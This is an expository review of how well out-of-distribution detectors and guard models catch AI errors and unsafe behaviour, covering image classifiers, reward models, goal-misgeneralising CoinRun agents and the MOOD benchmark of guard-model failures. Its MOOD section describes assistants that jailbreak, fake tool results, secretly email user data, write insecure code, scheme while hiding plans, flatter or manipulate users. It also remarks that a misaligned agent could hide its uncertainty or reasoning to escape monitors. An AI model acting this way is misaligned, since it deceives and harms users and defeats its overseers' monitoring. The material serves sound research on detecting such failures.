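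They first simulated a detector that identifies every OOD input correctly, which was possible because they knew the source of each image. Even with new classes, its median recall for the classifier's errors was below 93%. It missed a larger share of the errors in the tests with altered photographs and adversarial attacks, where many of its alarms were also for images that the classifier had got right. In a paper that reported only OOD results, this detector would have had a perfect score.

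The ranking of six real monitors, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting the model's errors or OOD inputs. Another of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training data's features and rejects anything outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs.

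Guérin and colleagues also found an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 would learn to treat those 127 as safe. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision (the share of its alarms that mark an error).

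Researchers can count a model's errors only if they know the right answers. These are easy to get for labelled photographs, and Guérin and colleagues reasonably say that researchers should measure errors directly in such cases. It is much harder to do this for failures that nobody has anticipated, which were the original reason for using OOD detectors. A developer can check how well a monitor catches known kinds of error, but has to assume that it will catch others.

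### A definition that depends on the model

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach a similar definition starting from a dispute about covariate shift. Some researchers want a detector to flag every photograph with an unusual appearance, and others want it to accept them all. Averly and Chao would accept the ones that the deployed classifier gets right and reject the rest. They would also reject familiar images that the classifier gets wrong and all images of unknown classes. They still call this "OOD detection", although under their definition an image can be OOD for one classifier and not for another.

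They tested several networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The next table shows each network's accuracy on three sets of unusual images from known classes, and the share of those images that the softmax score accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Researchers collected the photographs in the last set because a classifier had confidently misclassified them. The three CLIP networks learned from pictures and captions, and the last of them is the most accurate.

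| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: right | 24.1% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| Sketches: accepted | 65.7% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Other styles: right | 36.2% | 60.6% | 77.6% | 87.7% |
| Other styles: accepted | 71.6% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Misleading photographs: right | 0.0% | 22.8% | 50.1% | 70.7% |
| Misleading photographs: accepted | 81.5% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

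The softmax score flagged fewer of the unusual images as the networks got better at classifying them. With the best network, the score accepted 96.1% of the images in other styles, slightly more than the 95% of ordinary photographs it accepted. This is a complete failure of OOD detection, but the network classified 87.7% of those images correctly, so most of the acceptances were correct. The dangerous result is ResNet-50's on the misleading photographs, because the network got all of them wrong and the score still accepted four fifths.

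Averly and Chao also report that a network's errors on unusual images become easier to separate from its correct answers as its accuracy on those images rises. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measure separation with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for accepting correctly classified images. A monitor that accepts every image has an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. That score rises from 0.75 at an accuracy of 60.6% to 0.93 at 87.7%, even though the monitor does not separate errors from correct answers at all.

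Their result for familiar images does not have this problem. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs, it generally let through a smaller share of the errors of more accurate networks. One ResNet trained with a newer recipe was an exception: it was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its errors were harder to catch. The old softmax score was the best of the five methods at this task for every network, while no method was consistently best for unknown classes.

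### Reward models

Errors also matter in *reward models*, which score how well a response to a prompt fits what people prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models and to check their answers. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on pairs of summaries, where it had to give the higher score to the summary people preferred. To create unfamiliar inputs, they translated the English prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

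They measured *calibration* as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tried to detect the translations with an energy score computed from the rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$ of the two responses:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the energy score |
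|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translated responses did more harm than translated prompts, and the score was also better at detecting them, although it was never very accurate. $S$ is also high whenever both rewards are low, so two bad answers to a familiar prompt look unfamiliar too.

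LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced random words to control how unfamiliar the text was. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. A confidence check would therefore do worst on slightly unfamiliar responses. The results for heavily scrambled text are weaker evidence, because it is unclear whether the summary people originally preferred is still better.

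### Wrong answers in reasoning

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD scores to look for errors directly. It counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination and treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Each token $v$ gets the logit $w_v^\top z + b_v$, where $z$ is the model's final feature vector, $w_v$ is a list of weights and $b_v$ is a constant.

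One of their scores, fDBD, estimates how far the features would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the leading token $\hat c$:

$$D(z,c) = \frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat c}-b_c)}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|}$$

If the leading token's logit is 2 higher and the two weight vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 4. The method divides this by the distance between $z$ and the mean feature vector of the training data, then averages over the most likely alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A low average suggests an error. The other score, NCI, subtracts the same mean from the features and measures how closely the result points towards the leading token's weight vector.

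A language model's training data are too large, and often too secret, for anyone to compute that mean. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as close to equal as possible. For a model without the constants $b_v$, this point is zero.

They tested the scores on common-sense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA). The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones. SelfCheckGPT, an existing method, checks several answers to the same question for contradictions.

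| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 61.9% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.2% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| NCI | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| fDBD | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

The new scores beat perplexity in every column and need only one answer, so they slow the model by about 2%. They are still modest error detectors, with AUROCs between 66% and 78%. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on a trivia dataset where answers are only a few tokens long.

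These scores probably no longer detect out-of-distribution inputs. With the mean set to zero, they involve no comparison with reference data, and NCI reduces to the largest logit divided by the length of the feature vector. They measure the model's confidence in the words it outputs. Many of the errors probably occurred on familiar questions, which an ordinary OOD detector should accept. The experiment fits Guérin and colleagues' advice, because it judges methods designed for OOD detection by the errors they find.

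### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A model can also be confident and competent while doing the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always put the coin at the far right during training. When they moved it, the agent often went past it and continued to the right-hand wall. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*.

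*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. The researchers trained a second agent on levels with moved coins to act as the expert. At each step, the original agent could choose its own action or take the expert's. They ran every method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

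Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next action. The other two used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to place familiar inputs near a central point and flags those that land far away. One applied it to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal features. All seven did better than never asking for help, but asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the five uncertainty methods and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

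The uncertainty methods triggered requests for help too late. They rarely did so when the agent reached the coin, and mostly did so after it had reached the wall, where there was nothing.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which a real designer could not do, to see how much better a method could be. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller that used the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that used the agent's features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It seems to have relied on ledges, where the coin often lay.

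Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no detector that uses only those features can register that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, because the features could represent the coin without the controller using that information, if ledges were a good enough guide.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Benjamin Plaut, 2026) describes an unpublished follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. In the other, which Plaut calls the heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and a method that compares several networks did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

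The heuristic works because an agent stuck at the wall spends more steps in the level than one that finds the coin quickly, so it is more likely to ask for help. With a 1% probability of asking at each step, the agent has an 18% chance of asking within 20 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Plaut points out that this helps only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal killed the agent, the request would come too late.

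CoinRun is only one game with one very small change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including other video games, mazes and simulated robot tasks. Its measure subtracts a penalty each time the agent uses the expert. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated OOD detector in the comparison, but the Mahalanobis distance, another such detector, performed close to chance in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

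Language-model agents can be cautious without a detector. In another project, Plaut and his colleagues told 12 language models that they could quit a task, and listed situations in which they must. Over 144 simulated tasks with software tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that a general instruction to be careful, which the study did not test, might have worked as well.

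### When asking for help is enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mathematically when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes by consulting a mentor. At step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it for all $T$ steps is the product

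$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, so an agent with a 0.1% risk per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor in a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

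Their central assumption, *local generalisation*, is that advice about one input is almost as good for a similar one. If $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, there must be a constant $L$ such that, for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.05 apart, using one input's advice for the other adds at most 0.5 percentage points of risk.

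This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. They then also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent who chooses the inputs can force a learner to make. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are spread out enough. Under these conditions, an agent can meet both goals by mostly following a standard learning algorithm and asking for help when an input differs too much from those it has already asked about.

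Even then, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. The proof also treats the agent's measurements of distance as exact, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In his example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1 mm spot is dangerous. He argues that a suitable representation would place the two far apart, and that the agent only needs some way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But the CoinRun agent seems to have lacked such a representation. If its features ignore the coin, a level with a moved coin looks close to a familiar one, and measuring distance with those features would not prompt the agent to ask for help.

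Plaut also expects that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, so he intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch an uncooperative agent after release.

### What happens as models generalise better

A model trained on more varied data can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a CoinRun agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. A detector that flagged every coin in the left half would correctly identify new positions, but most of its alarms would be useless as warnings of failure. For the same reason, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts a robot's failures by combining the unfamiliarity of its observations with a measure of uncertainty about its next actions.

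Averly and Chao's results allow a rough test of this idea. They cover newly collected photographs, chosen much as the original ImageNet ones were, and the sketches, which depict the same 1,000 classes.

| Network | Errors on new photographs | Errors on sketches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.6% | 75.9% | 2.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.5% | 64.5% | 1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.2% | 51.8% | 1.7 |
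| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24.2% | 40.4% | 1.7 |

ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet, made errors 2.8 times as often on sketches as on photographs. For the CLIP network of similar design, the ratio was only about 1.6. This fits the idea that broader training weakens the link between unfamiliar inputs and errors, but sketches may also be familiar to CLIP, since its training images from the web probably include many. The better CLIP networks made fewer errors on both kinds of image, and the ratio hardly changed.

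Alarms become less useful as networks improve, even if the ratio of error rates on the two kinds of image stays the same. If a detector flagged every sketch and nothing else, 76% of its alarms would mark an error with ResNet-50 and 40% with the best CLIP network. If later networks made a tenth as many errors as that CLIP network on both kinds of image, only 4% of the alarms would mark an error, or 24 false alarms for each real one.

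A model's uncertainty may predict failure better than the unfamiliarity of its input does. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer predicted whether that answer was correct, even in chat models, whose probabilities are badly calibrated. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. But results on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal, and an agent that is better at reaching its goals could do more damage when it has the wrong one.

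Testing the link between unfamiliarity and failure in language models would require the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, such as a mathematics problem in plain English and in Morse code. Otherwise, unfamiliar inputs might produce more errors because the tasks are harder. Researchers could give these pairs to increasingly capable models, using one fixed detector so that its scores did not change with the model. If the error rates on the two forms converged as the models improved, unfamiliarity would be becoming a less useful warning. The researchers would also need to record how serious the errors were, because a few catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs could justify the alarms even if the error rates were the same.

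## Do out-of-distribution detectors catch unsafe behaviour by language models?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a useful safety monitor for a language model only if unsafe conversations tend to look less familiar than harmless ones. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether they do. It measures how many unsafe conversations a guard model catches, with and without an OOD detector, when the training data contain no examples of that kind of failure.

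### Leaving failures out of the training data

Existing guard models are hard to test in this way. Their developers have trained them on huge collections of known failures, so researchers would have to invent several new kinds of failure. Developers would then probably add these to the next guard's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by training their own monitors on a narrow dataset, so they know which failures it lacks.

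The dataset starts from the prompts in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model graded how harmful they were. This produced 85,164 conversations labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The seven test sets contain other kinds of failure:

| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations |
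|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised, for example, by a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or non-existent function worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans to harm the user and hides the plan in its reply | 1,006 |
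| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Nudges the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The prompts in the first four sets are unlike those in the training data. The other three sets use prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are unusual. The scheming conversations include the assistant's reasoning, in which it states its plan. In one, it plans to encourage self-harm and then advises an angry driver to take a walk along the side of the road. A model that kept such plans out of its visible reasoning would be harder to catch.

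Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether the failures were missing from the guard's training data. It found controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the training conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some of the controlling examples are real, they may partly explain why the guard did so well on that test set.

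The monitors are built on language models whose pretraining data certainly included text about ciphers and insecure code. The test sets are therefore out-of-distribution only relative to the safety data, which Feng and colleagues consider the right reference.

### The guard and the detectors

The guard is a pretrained language model with an extra output layer, which Feng and colleagues trained to predict whether a conversation is unsafe. They combined it with two main detectors:

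- For the perplexity detector, they fine-tuned a language model to predict the text of the safe training conversations, including the user's messages. The OOD score is this model's perplexity on the conversation.
- For the Mahalanobis detector, they recorded the guard's own activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation's activations from these.

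The scores are on different scales. A Mahalanobis distance is usually between 50 and 100, and the guard's outputs are much smaller. The monitor therefore multiplies the OOD score $d(x)$ by a constant $\lambda$ before adding it to the guard's score $g(x)$:

$$S(x) = g(x) + \lambda\, d(x)$$

Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ as high as they could without lowering recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use any of the seven new failures to choose $\lambda$. They combined the two detectors by putting their OOD scores on a common scale and averaging them.

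Using a weighted sum of the two scores differs from raising an alarm whenever either monitor would. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 7. A conversation with a guard score of 2 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 scores 8 and triggers an alarm. A much stranger conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 100 scores only 6 and does not. A confident mistake by the guard can therefore cancel a high OOD score.

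### What the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of safe conversations from the familiar source.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
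| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

With both detectors, average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard already caught. For the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks accounted for more than two fifths of that gain.

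The monitors caught almost no insecure code and almost no deception about missing tools. In one coding conversation, the assistant completes a program for tracking car repairs. Its answer looks like ordinary code but has a serious flaw. It puts whatever the user types straight into a database command, which would let an attacker change the command.

Feng and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five guards and used the highest score, hoping that the guards' scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. But the scores were highly correlated, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly worse than for a single guard.

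Another approach was to ask an instruction-tuned model to rate how well a conversation complied with a set of written principles. Average recall was only 18.2%, because the model occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, which forced the alarm threshold to an extreme value. Recall was zero with the other five base models tested. Adding the model's stated uncertainty to the guard's score raised the guard's average recall to 41.2%.

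### Why the two detectors miss different failures

Perplexity works best when many tokens are surprising. A sycophantic reply is full of extravagant praise, so its average perplexity is high. In one of the missing-tools conversations, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Few of the tokens are surprising, so they barely raise the average.

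The Mahalanobis detector depends on how the guard represents a conversation. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B model and found that familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, so the detector did not score them as very unusual. Insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay further away, and adding the detector produced the largest relative gains in recall on them.

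The absolute improvement on those failures, however, was small. With this guard, the Mahalanobis detector raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 55.7% to 62.2% on sycophancy. Any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms, so the relative figures make the explanation look stronger than it is. The explanation is still consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that a classifier's features can omit information its training task did not require.

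The improvement also depended on which activations the detector used. With Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall by 6 points when it used the trained guard's activations at the last token. It gained only 0.5 points when it averaged the guard's activations over all tokens, and at most 1.2 points when it used the original pretrained model. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard makes its prediction from it. This result may be a problem for designs such as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which averages over tokens. That system also scores each input by its distance to the safe or unsafe training examples, whichever is smaller, so its OOD detector does not flag attacks that resemble known ones and the classifier has to catch them.

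### Larger models and more varied training data

Larger Qwen2.5 models made better monitors. The guard's average recall was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors raised these figures to 36.7%, 38.8% and 43.5%. The smallest guard with detectors had slightly higher recall than a guard about 20 times its size without them.

The Gemma 2 results are less encouraging. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, while adding just the Mahalanobis detector raised it to 43.0%. The monitor that combined this model with both detectors did worse than the one based on the 9-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings.

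A developer could also try to improve the guard by training it on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B by training seven more guards, each on the original data plus six of the seven test sets, and measuring each guard's recall on the set left out. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, and recall on hidden tool calls rose from 2.8% to 40.7%. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

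Some of this improvement came from similarities between the test sets. For example, a guard trained on hidden tool calls caught 28.4% of the conversations about missing tools, up from 0.6%. To separate this effect from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues trained guards on one extra test set each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The guard trained on six sets was clearly better than these separate guards combined on scheming and hidden tool calls, worse on jailbreaks, and about as good on the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety does not reliably help a guard recognise new failures.

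This comparison probably underestimates the benefit of variety. Each of the six separate guards may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%.

The guards trained on varied data caught an average of 51.8% across the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. The detectors were slightly better on sycophancy and controlling behaviour and clearly better on jailbreaks, but far worse on scheming and tool deception. Feng and colleagues report results for the detectors only with narrowly trained guards, so it is unclear how much the detectors would add to a guard trained on more varied data.

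### The price in false alarms

The thresholds limit false alarms on familiar conversations but not on harmless conversations that look unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues tested for this second kind of false alarm with safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, while the monitor with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. The same monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code. In these two cases, how unfamiliar the detector rated a text evidently had little to do with how dangerous it was.

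Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are unsafe and 10,000 are harmless but as unfamiliar to the monitor as the Swahili set. The other 989,900 are harmless and familiar, and every monitor in the table below flags about 9,900 of them. The table also shows how many unsafe conversations each monitor would catch if those conversations were as hard to detect as the average MOOD test set.

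| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | False alarms on unfamiliar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 39 | 0 |
| Guard and uncertainty rating | 41 | 110 |
| Guard and perplexity | 43 | 1,090 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 45 | 9,840 |
| Guard and both detectors | 46 | 9,780 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 45 | 760 |

Adding both detectors to the guard catches about 7 more unsafe conversations but raises about 9,800 more false alarms, or roughly 1,400 for each extra conversation caught. The guard alone raises about 250 false alarms for each unsafe conversation it catches. Adding only the perplexity detector catches more than half of the extra conversations and raises about as many false alarms for each one as the guard alone does.

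The operator could instead lower the guard's threshold so that it flags 2% of familiar safe conversations, which gives an average recall of 44.1%. In this example, the guard would catch 44 unsafe conversations and raise about 19,800 false alarms on familiar text. Using both detectors gives nearly the same result, with 46 caught and about 19,700 false alarms in total. The detectors therefore add much less in this example than the rise in recall suggests.

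Out-of-distribution detectors look much better if the operator can add examples of harmless but unusual inputs to their reference data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This fix takes little effort, but Swahili is an unusually convenient case because 20 examples represent the whole group.

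The repair could also make unsafe conversations in Swahili harder to catch. Once Swahili is familiar, the out-of-distribution detector is less likely to flag them, so catching them depends more on the guard. MOOD contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it cannot be used to measure the size of this effect.

### Would a deployed guard benefit as much?

The largest model in these tests has 32 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024. The Qwen results suggest that OOD detectors would still help larger guards, but the Gemma results make this less certain. The difference in training data probably matters more, because companies train their guards on far more kinds of failure than Feng and colleagues did.

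The experiment with six extra test sets suggests that a detector would help less if the guard had broader training. The detector's reference data would also be broader, which should reduce false alarms. For example, a company with customers in Kenya would already have plenty of harmless Swahili in that data. But broader data could also make unsafe conversations look more familiar. Detectors for images and time series got worse when their familiar data became more varied, and the same may be true here.

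On the other hand, the failures that remain after broad safety training may be stranger than those in MOOD, and so easier for an OOD detector to find. A developer could test this by removing one kind of failure at a time from a production guard's training data and measuring whether a detector helps catch it.

### Learning only from safe text

Another approach is to train a detector without unsafe examples. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe T3, which learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything sufficiently different. They trained it on about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for AI assistants.

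T3 uses three small language models to turn each prompt into three feature vectors. For each vector, it computes four measures of how the new prompt relates to its neighbours. Precision and density use a region around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. Precision records whether the new prompt lies inside any of these regions, and density records how many it lies inside. Recall and coverage use a similar region around the new prompt, large enough to reach its nearest neighbours among the other *new* prompts, and record how many reference prompts fall inside it. (Recall here does not mean the share of unsafe inputs caught.) T3 then learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts.

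Suppose each prompt's features are a single number, $k$ is 1, and the reference prompts are at 0, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 6 is far outside all of their regions. If the nearest other new prompt is at 6.5, the region around 6 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. If the nearest other new prompt is at 1.5, the radius is 4.5 and the region includes the reference prompt at 2. A prompt's coverage value therefore depends on the other new prompts in the batch.

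Two of T3's measures depend on the batch, which matters because a test batch contains many harmful prompts from the same collection, while a real service might receive only one among thousands of ordinary requests. Without those two measures, T3's FPR@95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. A test with harmful prompts as rare as they are in practice would show which figures are more realistic.

The table compares AUROCs for one version of T3 with those of the small guard model DuoGuard and a plain Mahalanobis detector that uses feature vectors from one of the same language models.

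| Harmful test set | T3 | DuoGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 99.4% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 96.8% | 87.9% | 62.3% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 82.4% | 27.2% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 86.2% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 80.1% | 41.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 60.8% | 85.3% | 25.2% |
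| XSTest (harmful requests) | 58.0% | 84.2% | 22.9% |

T3 did extremely well on abusive posts, but the guard did much better than T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest. The plain Mahalanobis detector had AUROCs far below 50% on several sets of harmful requests, so it usually rated them as more familiar than safe prompts. This may be because a harmful request can be a short, grammatical instruction much like any other.

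The strong results on abusive posts are also less informative than they look, because the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, while the harmful texts in those tests are social media posts and comments. A detector could tell the two apart by their style, and might flag a friendly post as readily as an abusive one. T3's results in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues describe the detector as trained only on English and report AUROCs of about 98% for toxic prompts in 14 languages, but they did not compare the toxic prompts with harmless ones in the same language. The Swahili results in MOOD show why this comparison is needed.

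The paper's main claim is that T3 reduces false positives by up to 40 times compared with specialised safety models. It defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but its figures seem to measure the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts, the reported 22.17% is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. The 2.0% reported on OffensEval therefore probably means that T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of the safe prompts. That 5% would be five times the false positive rate that Feng and colleagues allowed.

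The test with 600 toxic prompts is the harder one, because its safe prompts are ones that language models sometimes refuse by mistake. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on other safe prompts of this kind, and its AUROC was 93.4%, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. So T3 can do well when its reference data include the harmless prompts most likely to be mistaken for harmful ones.

HH-RLHF contains pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. When the preferred responses served as the safe data, neither T3 nor any other method tested did much better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic text and differ little from the rejected ones. However, an appendix lists HH-RLHF among the sources of T3's safe training prompts. The researchers recommend using T3 to screen for clearly unusual text and a model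 that can reason about intent for cases near the boundary.

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into a program that runs language models and had it check the output about every 20 tokens, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. This slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6% in tests with a very small language model.

### Unusual processing behind ordinary answers

An unsafe answer may look normal, especially if a person cannot easily check it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the problem of detecting unusual processing inside the model instead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the problem, and the research group EleutherAI has tested several methods on models with a known quirk.

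Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names in the "Alice" group, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer, if it contained one of 16 names in the "Bob" group. The researchers trained detectors on the models' activations on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could separate Alice from Bob on hard questions with new names. A detector that only reacted to difficulty would fail this test, because both groups of questions were hard.

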